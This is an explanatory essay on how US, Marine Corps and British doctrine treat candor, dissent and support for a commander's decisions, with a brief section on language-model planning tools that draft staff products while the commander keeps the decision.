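# Candor and disciplined disagreement in military headquarters, from mission command doctrine to AI recommendations

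## What are mission command, a commander's staff and professional disagreement?

Western armies require officers to carry out lawful orders and to tell a superior when a plan looks wrong, and these duties can conflict. Officers most often face both at once in a headquarters, where the commander decides what a unit will do and a group of officers, the staff, helps the commander decide. Professional disagreement here means an officer's reasoned objection to a plan or an order, made in the course of duty. What an officer can do with such an objection depends on how the army divides decisions between superiors and subordinates. Many Western armies say they use the same method for dividing them, called mission command.

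### Mission command

Under mission command, the superior states the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019), usually cited as ADP 6-0, defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Nobody knows enough during a battle to make every important decision, and the officer on the spot often sees more than the headquarters does. Older American texts use the term more loosely. By 2012 it had come to mean both a philosophy and a staff function, and Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, present the 2019 edition as a revision that draws on lessons since then.

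Mission command began as a Prussian idea. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers looked for a way to command large armies over long distances. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, held that commanders should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to the officers below them. The German army wrote the method, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

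The U.S. Army names seven principles of mission command. Competence comes first, since a commander who doubts that a captain can do the job will not leave the captain alone to do it. Trust must be mutual, so the captain must also believe that the commander will stand behind a sensible decision that turns out badly. Shared understanding is a common grasp of the situation and the problem, which people, including juniors, build by talking frankly. The commander's intent states an operation's purpose and the conditions that count as success. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and the Army's rule of thumb is that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

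Mission orders follow from the commander's intent. They set out the result and the reason for it, with as little as possible about method. Disciplined initiative is action that a subordinate takes without new orders, but within the intent, when the situation has changed. The Army treats it as a duty rather than a permission. The other six principles require risk acceptance. Some of the subordinates' independent decisions will fail, and the commander has to tolerate honest mistakes, but not repeated ones or ones outside the intent.

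Mission command gives subordinates more freedom in some operations than in others. A pursuit leaves plenty of room for initiative, while an air assault needs tight control because it depends on exact timing. The German army itself had trouble balancing initiative and control. In May 1940, when Ewald von Kleist was moving an armoured group through the Ardennes on narrow roads, some of his subordinates disregarded their assigned routes. On the second morning he blamed the resulting problems on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse.

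Peacetime habits also hinder mission command. A 2025 article in War Room, a U.S. Army War College publication, reviewed 52 student research projects on mission command and found that the Army had struggled to apply it in garrison (at home bases, away from operations). The students named overly bureaucratic routines among the causes.

### Why delegation needs honest reports

A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but still answers for how the subordinate uses it. This includes decisions the commander does not see, based on facts that other people hold. If those people withhold the facts, the commander will keep delegating, believing that all is well.

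The U.S. Army gives an example of how easily this happens. A unit has a secondary task and just enough troops for it. Higher headquarters detaches one company to help elsewhere, then later another, and each transfer makes sense on its own. At some point the unit can no longer do its task. The higher commander is unlikely to notice exactly when, because no single decision caused it, but the unit's own commander knows. The Army therefore makes the subordinate responsible for speaking up and the superior responsible for asking.

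Superiors can also discourage subordinates from giving them information. The Army warns that commanders whose subordinates hesitate to bring bad news are likely to work from faulty assumptions. Ulysses Grant complained that General George Meade, whom he otherwise admired, at times made it unpleasant for people to approach him, even with information and even in battle.

Advice also matters because mission command can spread a commander's mistake. If a commander dictates every movement and gets one wrong, the error may stay with that movement. Under mission command, subordinates improvise around a stated purpose, so a badly chosen purpose spoils everything they improvise, and more capable subordinates pursue it faster. The commander's intent is therefore the thing most worth questioning, and questioning it is least disruptive before anyone acts on it.

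### The staff officer and the subordinate commander

Staff officers gather information, plan and advise, but do not command. A brigade, an army unit of a few thousand soldiers, has staff sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics, among others, and an executive officer who is also second in command. Each section keeps what the Army calls a running estimate, a continuously updated judgment of the situation in its field and what the commander could feasibly do.

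A battalion commander in the same brigade, unlike a staff officer, has legal authority to enforce orders. The U.S. Army says command belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. The battalion commander leads several hundred soldiers, answers for them, and chooses how to carry out the mission. If the resources look too thin or the likely losses too high, the battalion commander tells the brigade commander, who then accepts the risk, finds more resources or changes the plan.

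The brigade's logistics officer is not responsible for such a unit. A staff officer acts in the commander's name and has delegated authority to settle routine matters, but can only persuade on anything larger. But staff officers see a plan when it is still a draft, whereas a battalion commander may not see it until it is an order. Staff officers therefore have much of the responsibility for catching a bad plan early, even though they have no power to stop it.

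### Seven planning steps

The US Army's standard method for planning with a full staff is the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide, quotes the official description of it as a planning methodology for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one way of carrying out the mission. The process has seven steps, and the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that newer manuals have replaced, already lists them in the familiar order. A dedicated planning manual now covers the process, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

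Suppose that a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge by dawn on Thursday.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff collects maps, reports and its own estimates. The brigade commander, a colonel, gives first guidance, and the battalions get a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the division's order really requires, what the enemy has near the bridge, how much time there is and what everyone is assuming. The colonel settles the wording of the brigade's mission and states an initial intent. A second warning order goes out.
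3. Course of action development. The staff devises several ways to do it, say a direct attack along the road and a crossing by boat upstream.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each option through against the enemy's likely reactions, a method soldiers call war-gaming.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the options against set criteria and recommends one.
6. Course of action approval. The colonel picks an option, alters one, or sends the staff back to think again. A third warning order tells the battalions what is coming.
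7. Orders production. The staff turns the choice into a full written order, which the colonel approves and issues.

Advice is welcome through the first five steps, and the colonel decides in the sixth. But the colonel already makes an important decision in step 2 by setting the mission and intent. A staff officer who thinks the brigade is solving the wrong problem does better to say so then, because the staff takes the problem as given in steps 3 to 5. After step 6, the whole staff carries out the decision, including those who recommended something else.

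The list does not show exactly when an order begins. The U.S. Army defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from a superior to subordinates, so the colonel can give one aloud at the end of the step 6 briefing, hours before a document exists. A warning order may also contain instructions, such as moving a battalion closer to the river, which the battalion has to obey while the staff is still arguing about boats.

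Headquarters often skip parts of the full sequence, and each omission removes a chance for someone to object. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reports that planning time is often extremely short, both on operations and at the Army's training centres, and that units then leave steps out. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article about avoidable planning mistakes, adds that commanders should give guidance when they receive the order, after mission analysis and before the order is final, but that not all do. It also criticizes staffs that rush into devising courses of action before they understand the problem.

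Commanders may also decide first and analyse afterwards. The U.S. Army accepts fast, experience-based decisions, favours them in large-scale combat, and suggests using the staff to check them if time allows. The check is a useful safeguard, but it can make disagreement harder. A staff officer can more easily tell a colonel that the upstream crossing is the weaker of two options before the colonel has announced that choice than afterwards.

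### Five ways to disagree

People use "dissent" for very different acts, which vary in when they happen, who hears about them, and whether the officer then carries out the order.

Professional disagreement is usually advice against a plan. While the staff compares options, the brigade's logistics officer tells the colonel that the upstream crossing will leave the lead battalion short of fuel by noon. The colonel can act on this or not. The officer hasn't disobeyed, because the colonel hasn't given an order yet.

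The logistics officer might also want the objection on record. Armies use a nonconcurrence for this, a formal recorded statement by a staff section or a command that it disagrees with a proposed action. The officer writes that the logistics section does not concur and gives the fuel figures. The plan can still go ahead, but the colonel has to approve it knowing that one section disagrees, and anyone who reviews the decision later can see the objection.

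Adapting a plan during execution is a response to changed facts. In late March 1945 J. Lawton Collins, commander of the American VII Corps, was supposed to meet the US Ninth Army near Paderborn and close a ring around the Ruhr, Germany's industrial region. German resistance held his leading troops short of the town, so Collins proposed to the Ninth Army's commander that they meet at the village of Lippstadt instead. They met there on 1 April, which achieved the plan's original purpose and trapped nearly 350,000 German soldiers. An officer who lost the argument about the boats on Tuesday would not be entitled to change the plan on Thursday if nothing at the river had changed.

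Whether an officer must refuse an order as unlawful depends on the law, not on the quality of the plan. If the colonel told a battalion commander to shoot the prisoners taken at the bridge because there were no guards to spare, the battalion commander would have to refuse. An order to attack the bridge by a foolish route may still be lawful.

The last act is to resign or protest in public. Heinz Guderian, who commanded a corps under Kleist in 1940, spent the first week of the campaign in France arguing with him and ignoring several of his directives. When Kleist wanted a short pause after the crossing of the Meuse, Guderian offered to resign and was surprised when Kleist accepted. Guderian was soon back with his corps. A resignation like this can stay inside the army, but an officer who goes to a newspaper takes the dispute outside the chain of command and puts more strain on the trust that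 mission command needs.

### Language models and planning tools

Software has begun to do some of the staff's drafting. A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers first adjust billions of numerical settings until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as useful. Its output depends heavily on its input, including how the user words the question and which documents the user supplies. The prose is usually fluent, even when it contains factual errors.

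An AI planning tool applies such a model, often together with maps, databases and other software, to a headquarters' problems. Given the division's order, an intelligence summary and the colonel's guidance, it can produce a draft mission analysis, several courses of action, a table comparing them, a recommendation and the text of an order. Most of this is staff work from steps 2 to 5 and step 7. Step 6 stays with the commander, who alone is accountable for what the brigade does. If the software ranks the upstream crossing first and the colonel remarks that it looks good, the colonel has not yet made a decision, so the logistics officer's warning about fuel is still ordinary advice.

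## What does American doctrine require of an officer who disagrees?

The logistics officer who expects the upstream crossing to leave a battalion without fuel has to decide whether to tell the colonel. American manuals mostly agree that officers should speak before the decision and support it afterwards, but they differ on whether candor is a duty, a permission or a virtue. If it is a duty, an officer who keeps quiet about the fuel has failed at the job. If it is a permission, the officer can speak without being disloyal but is also free to say nothing. If it is a virtue, the service admires officers who speak, and one who stays silent falls short of an ideal without breaking a rule.

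### Duty, permission or virtue

The U.S. Army's *Army Leadership and the Profession* (2019), which officers usually cite as ADP 6-22, treats candor as a virtue. It discusses candor under personal courage, one of the seven Army Values. Courage can be physical or moral, and moral courage "also expresses itself as candor—being frank, honest, and sincere with others". The passage counts giving carefully considered professional judgment to subordinates, peers or superiors as an expression of courage, but it does not order an officer to speak up in any particular situation.

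The classification is imperfect, because the Army also says that every soldier must internalize the seven values. That makes candor a virtue that soldiers are obliged to have. Still, an obligation to be brave is hard to apply to a particular staff meeting. One officer may keep quiet because the fuel figures are shaky and another because he fears the colonel, but the second can always claim that the figures needed more work.

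The Army is much more definite about what follows the decision: "Under typical circumstances, a leader executes a superior leader's decision with enthusiasm." The stated exception is an unlawful order. Enthusiasm is more than obedience. An officer who draws up the fuel plan correctly but lets the whole section see that he disagrees with it has obeyed without enthusiasm. Just before this sentence, the Army says that a leader must sometimes stand firm and disagree with a supervisor on ethical grounds. When an officer thinks a lawful order is wrong, the two statements together seem to call for firm disagreement and then enthusiastic execution, and they leave the officer to work out how to get from one to the other.

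The 2019 edition added a discussion of followers, but its main example is an experienced soldier who cleans a rifle before being ordered to, which no superior would object to. The manual's account of informal leadership is closer to the logistics officer's problem, since it includes making formal leaders "aware of something they need to know". So is the story of Lieutenant Vernon Baker, whose company had two-thirds of its men killed or wounded in an attack near Viareggio, Italy, in 1945. His commander ordered a withdrawal, and Baker protested that they had to stay and fight. The manual doesn't include the commander's reply, but the Army holds Baker up as an inspiration even though he protested after the order.

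The current wording may differ. The Army issued a second change to the manual on 6 February 2025, according to *Service does not Require Silence*, a blog post by Angry Staff Officer, a National Guard lieutenant colonel.

In May 2025 the Army also published FM 1, *The Army: A Primer to Our Profession of Arms*, which covers what soldiers owe each other, civilian leaders and their fellow citizens (Stenson, 2025, *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms*). The Army shipped printed copies to its cadet and new-officer courses for the classes of 2025 and 2026, according to Military Times' *Army releases new primer on organization purpose for leaders* (2025), so many new lieutenants will first encounter the Army's view of disagreement in this book. They may wonder how binding it is, because the Army's announcement calls it a doctrinal primer, while Colonel Chase Metcalf, an Army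 War College instructor who admires it, calls it "decidedly non-doctrinal" and a guide that demands judgment.

FM 1 says that obedience does not preclude raising concerns, which allows a lieutenant to object but does not require it. It also makes looking out for the mission a duty. This seems to imply a duty to speak when silence would endanger the mission, but the lieutenant has to draw that inference alone. Followers must also know when to "salute and move out", which is difficult to judge because saluting too early withholds useful advice and a lieutenant who objects for too long becomes a nuisance.

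The Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, MCDP 1, *Warfighting* (1997), tells subordinates to "consider it their duty to provide honest, professional opinions" until the commander has reached and stated a decision, even when they disagree with the senior. Afterwards they must "support it as if it were their own". A Marine logistics officer who says nothing about the fuel has therefore failed in this duty, even if the reason was shyness. But the duty doesn't cover repeating an opinion if the commander seems not to have taken it in.

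"As if it were their own" also applies to how the officer talks about the order to other people. An officer who tells the fuel section that "the colonel wants us to go by boat" passes on the order but disowns it. The Marine Corps wants the officer to explain the crossing as the plan's author would, including why it is worth the trouble.

### Staff manuals, the oath and submarines

The Army's current staff manuals, FM 6-0 on staff organization and FM 5-0 on planning, give officers several occasions to speak during planning. They also have a reason to speak, because one of a staff's primary functions is to help the commander make timely and accurate decisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff facilitation of commander decision making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations). A logistics officer who hides a fuel shortage fails to do this. That function supports a duty to inform, which is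 narrower than a duty to disagree. The officer could report the shortage accurately without saying that it makes the plan a bad one.

Staff methods can also hide a disagreement. A staff that scores courses of action may give some criteria, such as speed or risk, more weight than others. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) contained errors on how to weight criteria and needed a correction in 2016. A staff that followed the original text could have given its commander a misleading ranking. An officer who doubts the weights would do better to say so before anyone adds up the scores, because a later objection looks like an attempt to change the winner.

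Joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. This definition establishes that the commander decides, but not whom the commander has to hear first.

The officer's oath offers a better basis for a duty to advise. National Defense University's *The Armed Forces Officer* (2016), which is written for officers of every service but is not doctrine, begins with the commission and the oath and treats them as an individual moral commitment. Enlisted soldiers and officers both swear to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the orders of the President and of the officers over them, while officers promise to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". The U.S. Army still derives an obligation to obey from the commission, so this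 difference does not permit officers to disobey their superiors. But if advising superiors is one of the duties of the office, an officer who withholds advice to stay out of trouble is not discharging those duties faithfully. This is an argument from the oath, and MCDP 1 is a better source for an officer who wants a rule to cite.

The Navy's submarine force has a more demanding habit, which sailors call forceful backup. A sailor who sees a shipmate about to make a mistake speaks up at once, firmly enough to stop it, whatever their ranks. Caudle (2020), then the vice admiral in charge of the force, describes the same culture in *Sustaining the Submarine Force’s Competitive Edge* without using the phrase. He writes that this culture "encourages and expects everyone to assess their ships, shipmates, and themselves", from junior sailors on watch in the engine room up to the captain. The word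 "expects" makes this closer to a duty than a permission.

Forceful backup is especially important on submarines. A boat may go for days or weeks without contact with higher headquarters, and its captain often decides what to do without consulting anyone ashore. If the captain is wrong, only the crew are in a position to notice. Backup also continues after the captain has given an order. A sailor who sees a colleague reach for the wrong valve speaks up even then, because the captain didn't want that valve turned. Most forceful backup concerns errors like this, which everyone would agree were mistakes once they saw them. Whether to cross a river upstream, however, is a matter of judgment, and a staff that argued about it as forcefully after the commander's decision as before could prevent the crossing altogether.

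### Marshall contradicts Pershing

FM 1 illustrates the courage to disagree with a story about George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War. In October 1917 he was a staff officer with the 1st Division in France. Accounts differ on whether he was a captain or a newly promoted major. General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces in Europe, watched a training exercise and then berated the division's commander, William Sibert, in front of his own officers. Marshall thought this was unfair. Decades later, he recalled putting a hand on Pershing's arm as the general turned to go, then pouring out the division's difficulties. Pershing said that his headquarters had troubles too. Marshall replied that the division had them every day and had to solve them before night.

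Other officers told Marshall that his career was over. But Pershing began taking him aside on later visits to ask what was really happening, and made him his aide in 1919. Twenty years later Marshall became chief of staff. Metcalf cites the story as an example of ethical leadership, in which Marshall risked his reputation even though Pershing seemed to have made up his mind.

The story shows that a frank officer can survive and rise, but not how often frank officers do, because people tell it for what Marshall became. A captain who took a general by the arm in 1917 and spent the rest of the war on supply duty would have shown just as much moral courage, but nobody would know his name. To learn whether candor helps or harms a career, one would need to follow a group of officers who objected, including those who left the Army early, and compare them with similar officers who kept quiet.

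Even as a single case, the story is less clear-cut than it looks. Marshall didn't become a general until 1936, and his promotion had many causes besides one conversation. By his own account, the worst he expected was a transfer from staff work to duty with troops, which he would have welcomed. His outburst didn't save Sibert, whom Pershing removed by the end of the year. Marshall also spoke in front of other officers after Pershing had given his verdict, which is roughly what the Army now advises officers not to do. He broke no rule, because Pershing had judged an exercise rather than given an order, but he did depend on Pershing's willingness to be challenged.

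The story in FM 1 seems meant to show lieutenants what courage looks like, not to predict their careers. But if they only read about men the Army later promoted, they may take it as a prediction anyway. Metcalf himself warns that at higher levels speaking truth to power "is not always welcomed and can come with a cost".

### When the colonel decides first

The rule works well when advice comes before the decision. But suppose the colonel reads the division's order and immediately announces that the brigade will cross upstream, before the staff has worked out any options. Read literally, MCDP 1 would then end the duty to give an opinion before anyone could perform it, because the commander has already stated a decision.

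The rule is a sort of bargain in which officers get a hearing and then fully support the decision, whichever way it goes. Here the colonel is asking for support without having given the hearing, which can't be what the rule is for.

The logistics officer could begin by asking whether the announcement is a decision or guidance. The colonel doesn't normally choose an option until the sixth step of the Army's planning sequence, so an early remark may only mean that the staff should examine the upstream option closely. But the colonel may answer that it's a decision, and he would be within his rights, because the U.S. Army accepts that leaders in dangerous or hurried situations give orders first and explain them later. In that case, the officer needs a rule for disagreeing after a decision has been made.

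General James Rainey gave guidance on when to disagree with a commander while he headed Army Futures Command, as Lieutenant Colonel David Gladish reports in an article for the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). Rainey accepts disagreement in private both before and after a decision. In public, by which he means small groups, he accepts it only before. The officer must always be respectful and bring a recommendation or an alternative. Although this is one general's guidance, and it permits disagreement rather than requiring it, it fits the case better than the literal wording of MCDP 1 does. The logistics officer can speak to the colonel privately, give the fuel figures, suggest sending a fuel column ahead or using the road, and then get on with the crossing.

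Private objections have a drawback that Rainey's limits don't address. If the intelligence officer has a doubt about the far bank and the engineer has one about the boats, and each goes to the colonel separately, the colonel hears small worries on different days. Had the officers met in one room, they might have realized that their doubts added up to a large one. An executive officer could partly solve this problem by collecting the sections' doubts and taking them to the colonel together.

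Asking for an alternative discourages idle complaint, but it can also silence someone who sees that the plan will fail and has nothing better to offer. A logistics officer's warning that the battalion will run out of fuel at noon can be correct even if the officer has no remedy.

An officer who has months rather than hours can be more persistent. The Marine Corps Association's *A Soldier's Dilemma* considers a Marine who thinks a programme is fundamentally mistaken, although it is approved and popular, its equipment has been delivered and training is under way. It advises him to prepare his case thoroughly, put it on paper and take it to his immediate superior, aiming to have the superior adopt the idea as his own. If that fails, he should recast the paper and keep trying through the chain of command. Even the service with the strictest rule about support therefore has a respectable tradition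 of continuing to argue after a decision. This approach suits programmes, which the Corps can change next year, but would be of very little use to a brigade about to make a crossing.

### When the facts change afterwards

Suppose the colonel heard everyone out, chose the upstream crossing and issued the order. On Wednesday night, enemy fire destroys several fuel trucks. The lead battalion will now run out of fuel at ten in the morning instead of noon.

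The logistics officer who reports this is supplying information needed to revise the plan, not dissenting. Army planning continues after the order goes out. According to the U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of its main manual on operations, the commander and staff continually assess operations and revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change part of an existing one. This doesn't settle whether a battalion commander may depart from the order without waiting for a new one.

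The Marine Corps' phrase about supporting a decision as if it were one's own is helpful here, because anyone whose plan it was would want to hear about the trucks at once. The Army's term, "enthusiasm," is a less reliable guide, because an officer who has spent two days talking up the crossing may be slow to believe that it is in trouble and even slower to report it.

A headquarters can make such reports less dependent on courage by agreeing beforehand which facts must reach the commander. The Army calls these the commander's critical information requirements. If the loss of fuel trucks is on the list, the officer has to report it, and nobody needs to wonder whether the officer is reopening Tuesday's argument. But observers at several warfighters, the Army's large exercises for headquarters staffs, found that staff processes often failed to meet the information requirements behind a commander's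 decisions, according to the U.S. Army article on staff support.

The case is harder to judge when no trucks burn. An officer who lost the argument can find something new every few hours, such as a slow convoy, a wet road or a recalculation that comes out slightly worse. Some of these matter, and others only repeat the old objection. One workable test is whether an officer who had favoured the upstream crossing would report the same thing. That officer would report that fuel consumption is running a fifth above the estimate, but not that the estimate had always looked tight. The test isn't perfect, since a supporter of the plan may miss what the sceptic knew to look for. In a doubtful case it is safer to tell the colonel, because that takes a few minutes and staying quiet could leave the battalion without fuel.

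### What the senior owes in return

A junior officer's duty to speak is of little use unless seniors have to listen, and here too the Marine Corps goes further than the Army. MCDP 1 requires seniors to encourage candor and not to hide behind their rank. The Marine Corps' *Leading Marines* adds rules that Lieutenant General Victor Krulak followed to promote innovation. Leaders should draw out their juniors' ideas and criticism so that the whole unit can consider them. They should make themselves accessible to subordinates, who must still go through the chain of command. They should also protect subordinates, who will make mistakes, and insist on their honest best thinking.

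The Army's language is softer. ADP 6-22 again presents openness as a virtue, describing humble, unselfish leaders as approachable and open to advice from followers. Individual commanders can do more. In his AUSA article, Gladish argues that an open-door policy isn't enough, and says that he held an hour-long first meeting with every member of his unit and sought out instructors and support staff to learn their concerns. His successor could stop all this without breaching Rainey's limits.

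These passages on candor also don't set out how a commander should answer. MCDP 1 requires seniors to encourage opinions but not to explain why they reject one. Rainey requires the junior to bring an alternative but doesn't require the commander to respond to it. So the colonel can thank the logistics officer and carry on, and the officer won't know whether the colonel considered the fuel figures. This matters most when the officer decides whether to repeat the point, which may save the operation if the colonel missed it but is tiresome if he has already considered it. A formal nonconcurrence at least puts the objection in writing.

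The Army acknowledges that disagreeing is risky but offers officers little protection. ADP 6-22 praises leaders who stand up for what they believe "regardless of the consequences". Gladish tells officers to speak despite possible negative consequences, and expects that some of the people who disagree with them will also evaluate their performance. Krulak's rule about protecting subordinates covers errors that juniors make when they show initiative, so it doesn't cover an officer whose objection was correct but irritating.

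Strong doctrine doesn't guarantee candor in practice, either. In a 2026 Marine Corps Gazette essay, a Marine Corps contributor complains of a professional environment that "values confidence over candor and velocity over deliberation". This is one writer's judgment, but it comes from the service under whose doctrine honest opinion is a duty and yes-men are not to be tolerated. Marines can know that rule and still notice which colleagues advance, and a colonel who hears an unwelcome opinion about fuel may influence the officer's next evaluation.

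## How do British and other armies' doctrines treat challenge to a superior?

A British logistics officer with the same doubts about fuel could cite a firmer text than a U.S. Army officer could. The British Army's Followership Doctrine Note, published in August 2023, covers how soldiers should support and question their leaders, and gives followers "a duty and responsibility to challenge". The U.S. Marine Corps comes closest to this with its duty to offer honest opinions until the commander decides. The British duty is wider because the British Army counts questioning a view, presenting an alternative and holding someone to account as forms of challenge.

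The Centre for Army Leadership at Sandhurst, the British officer academy, issued the note two years after the British Army's *Army Leadership Doctrine* (2021). The centre's *Army leadership publications* page still listed both in August 2026. The doctrine is unclear about how strictly officers must follow it. Its opening pages describe the contents as mandatory regulations or an approved code of practice, but the preface presents them as a guide to self-improvement.

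The British Army defines followership as the act of willingly accepting other people's influence in order to achieve a shared outcome. Rank therefore doesn't determine who is following. A brigadier who takes an engineer's advice about a riverbank is temporarily the follower. The Army also calls following a choice, although it can punish people for disobeying. It acknowledges that leaders and followers are often also superiors and subordinates, and that a hierarchy needs disciplined compliance. The duty to challenge thus operates within a duty to obey. The soldier's oath, which the British Army (2026) reprints in its *Values and Standards* booklet, includes a promise to obey all orders of the monarch and of the officers set over the soldier.

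### From feedback to disobedience

The British Army places challenge on a spectrum, with feedback at the mild end. Feedback is information or a view about how something went or is going. The Army wants the person giving it to intend an improvement, suggest something the other person can act on, and consider how it will feel to hear it. For example, when a brigade is planning to seize a bridge, the logistics officer gives feedback by telling the planners that their fuel table leaves out the return journey.

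In constructive challenge, the officer goes further and tells the brigade commander that the upstream crossing rests on a mistaken assumption, or that another option deserves more attention. The Army asks for "high intellectual friction and low social friction", a phrase from Timothy Clark, who writes about teams. People should be able to argue hard about the fuel and stay on good terms.

Intelligent disobedience, where a subordinate contravenes an instruction, is the most extreme form of challenge. The Army has two situations in mind. In one, the follower has new or conflicting information, or faces a moral dilemma, that the leader doesn't know about and might not hear about in time. For example, if a battalion commander finds the approach to the crossing mined and the radio has failed, they might cross elsewhere to serve the same intent. In the other, the follower judges the order itself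 to be immoral, unethical or unlawful. The Army distinguishes both from wilful disobedience, which remains a serious offence under military law.

The British Army's 2021 doctrine requires subordinates to refuse orders they judge immoral, unethical or illegal, while the 2023 note requires them to challenge such orders. The softer wording probably doesn't lower the standard, since the Army requires soldiers to comply with legal orders and the 2021 text still stands. But an officer who had read only the 2023 note might think that protesting was enough.

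The older doctrine also explains intelligent disobedience with a comparison from the American writer Ira Chaleff. A blind man tells his guide dog that he wants to cross the road, but the dog sees a car coming and refuses to move. Both are comfortable with this arrangement. The comparison fits the mined approach well, because the battalion commander can see something that the brigade commander can't. It fits a dispute over judgment less well, because the dog doesn't judge whether the man has good reason to cross.

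British doctrine gives more room for moral objections than the American texts do. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to carry out orders enthusiastically, with a stated exception for unlawful ones. The British Army says that if a follower believes a leader's direction to be immoral, unlawful or unjust, loyalty to the organisation and to the follower's own beliefs must prevail. "Unjust" could cover a great deal. A battalion commander may think it unjust that the same battalion leads every assault, but a brigade's attack should not depend on that objection. The British Army relies on the officer's judgment to keep the exception narrow.

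The note also leaves tone to judgment. It warns that others could see an unconstructive or disrespectful challenge as insubordinate and as an attempt to undermine the leader's credibility. This applies to gestures too, since a raised eyebrow at the leader's direction can spread dissent through a team. William McRaven, a retired American admiral quoted in the note, makes a similar point about officers who voice no concern to the commander and then roll their eyes in the team room.

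The warning is reasonable, but the person who judges whether a challenge is disrespectful is usually the one who received it. A commander who dislikes the fuel figures can find fault with the way the officer presented them. The Army's answer is that leaders must create psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take risks with one another without suffering for it. It adopts Clark's four-stage account, in which newcomers first feel accepted, then free to ask questions and make mistakes, then trusted to contribute, and finally able to question how things are done without reprisal. But the duty to challenge applies in full from the start, so a logistics officer new to the headquarters has it before developing the safety that is meant to make it bearable.

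### Five kinds of follower

To describe how people behave under a leader, the note uses a model that Robert Kelley, an American academic, published in 1992. It sorts followers by how actively they engage and by how far they think for themselves. The differences are easy to see around the brigade's planning table:

- The exemplary follower, or "star", works out that the fuel will run short, tells the commander and helps to find a remedy.
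- The alienated follower, or "cynic", works it out too, then says so only to friends afterwards.
- The passive follower, or "sheep", hasn't checked the figures because nobody asked.
- The conformist, or "yes" person, is busy and eager, and praises the upstream crossing because the commander likes it.
- The pragmatist, or "survivor", waits to see which opinion will be safest.

The Army treats these types as changeable, because leaders, colleagues, the task and the unit's climate all influence how someone follows. A star under one brigade commander may become a survivor under the next. The note adds that conformity can help a harmful leader, and that some subordinates go along for security and others in the hope of gain. It also acknowledges that two of the British Army's strengths, its clear hierarchy and strong regimental loyalties, add to the pressure to conform by making it harder to stand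 apart from the group.

Gary Allen, a British officer who has commanded a battalion, criticises the model on the British defence website Wavell Room. He objects that only one of its five types is any good and proposes his own list. One entry is the "Slido soldier", named after an app for sending in questions anonymously. When Allen held discussion groups in his Gurkha battalion, some junior soldiers stayed silent in front of the person who wrote their annual reports. When he let them use the app, they sent in many relevant and challenging points.

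Allen offers several explanations, including his own leadership style, the risk of contradicting someone who influences promotion, and the respect for seniors that he found among Gurkhas. He gives no numbers, and this was one battalion. Still, the episode is more informative than most anecdotes about candor, because the soldiers evidently had opinions and began to share them once they could do so anonymously. Someone using Kelley's model could easily have classified these soldiers as "sheep", although they had thought about the matter and decided that speaking up was not worth it.

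An app wouldn't help the logistics officer, since everyone would know who had sent the message about fuel. Another of Allen's types, the confidant, is closer to that case. The confidant is typically an adjutant (the commanding officer's personal staff officer), a quartermaster or a regimental sergeant major. More than once, these people told Allen they were uncomfortable with a decision he was about to make, and he reconsidered. He notes that they had unusual access to him. A staff officer who sees the brigade commander only at formal briefings would need more courage to say the same thing.

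### How the Iraq Inquiry led to a guide

The note's practical advice is in an appendix that originated outside the Army. On 6 July 2016, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into British involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009 published its 2.6-million-word report. Chilcot concluded that the government had failed to achieve its stated objectives and that the British military role had ended a very long way from success.

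According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), the report suggested that the government was prone to groupthink, which the ministry defines as people conforming in their thinking until their decisions become irrational or dysfunctional. It linked this to too little challenge and diversity of thought. It also attributed the failure to the government not properly understanding Iraq, not looking far enough ahead to the period after the fighting, and having procedures that obstructed the flow of evidence.

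The Cabinet Office turned these lessons into a ten-question checklist for anyone planning an operation, and the Ministry of Defence wrote a guide to "reasonable challenge". *The Good Operation*, a handbook the ministry published on 18 January 2018, combined the two. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence* page, the ministry also listed plans for training on challenge at the Defence Academy and a conference that July to review progress.

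The handbook tells planners to expose their assumptions to outside criticism and build challenge into the options they offer ministers. It suggests red-teaming, in which an independent group attacks the plan, and pre-mortems, in which planners imagine that the operation has already failed and ask why. It also tells planners to worry if they seem to be working from a best-case scenario, or if something is obviously wrong and nobody is questioning it. In those cases, the Ministry of Defence tells them, "it is your duty to invite and offer challenge".

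The ministry also says that the handbook is not military doctrine. It wrote it mainly for its own decision-makers, who include civil servants and advise ministers. Five years later the Army reprinted the guide in a doctrine note, replacing "reasonable" with "constructive" and making very few other changes.

Applying the Iraq evidence to military headquarters needs some care, because it mostly concerns ministers, officials and the most senior officers, whose relationships differ from those between a commander and a staff. In a 2013 Chatham House paper, de Waal found that politicians and civil servants had been reluctant to challenge military opinion, partly because they didn't want to appear to interfere with military planning. The remedies described by the UK Government (2018) also concerned this senior level, such as full discussion in the National Security Council based on papers that departments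 have tested, with formal minutes of decisions.

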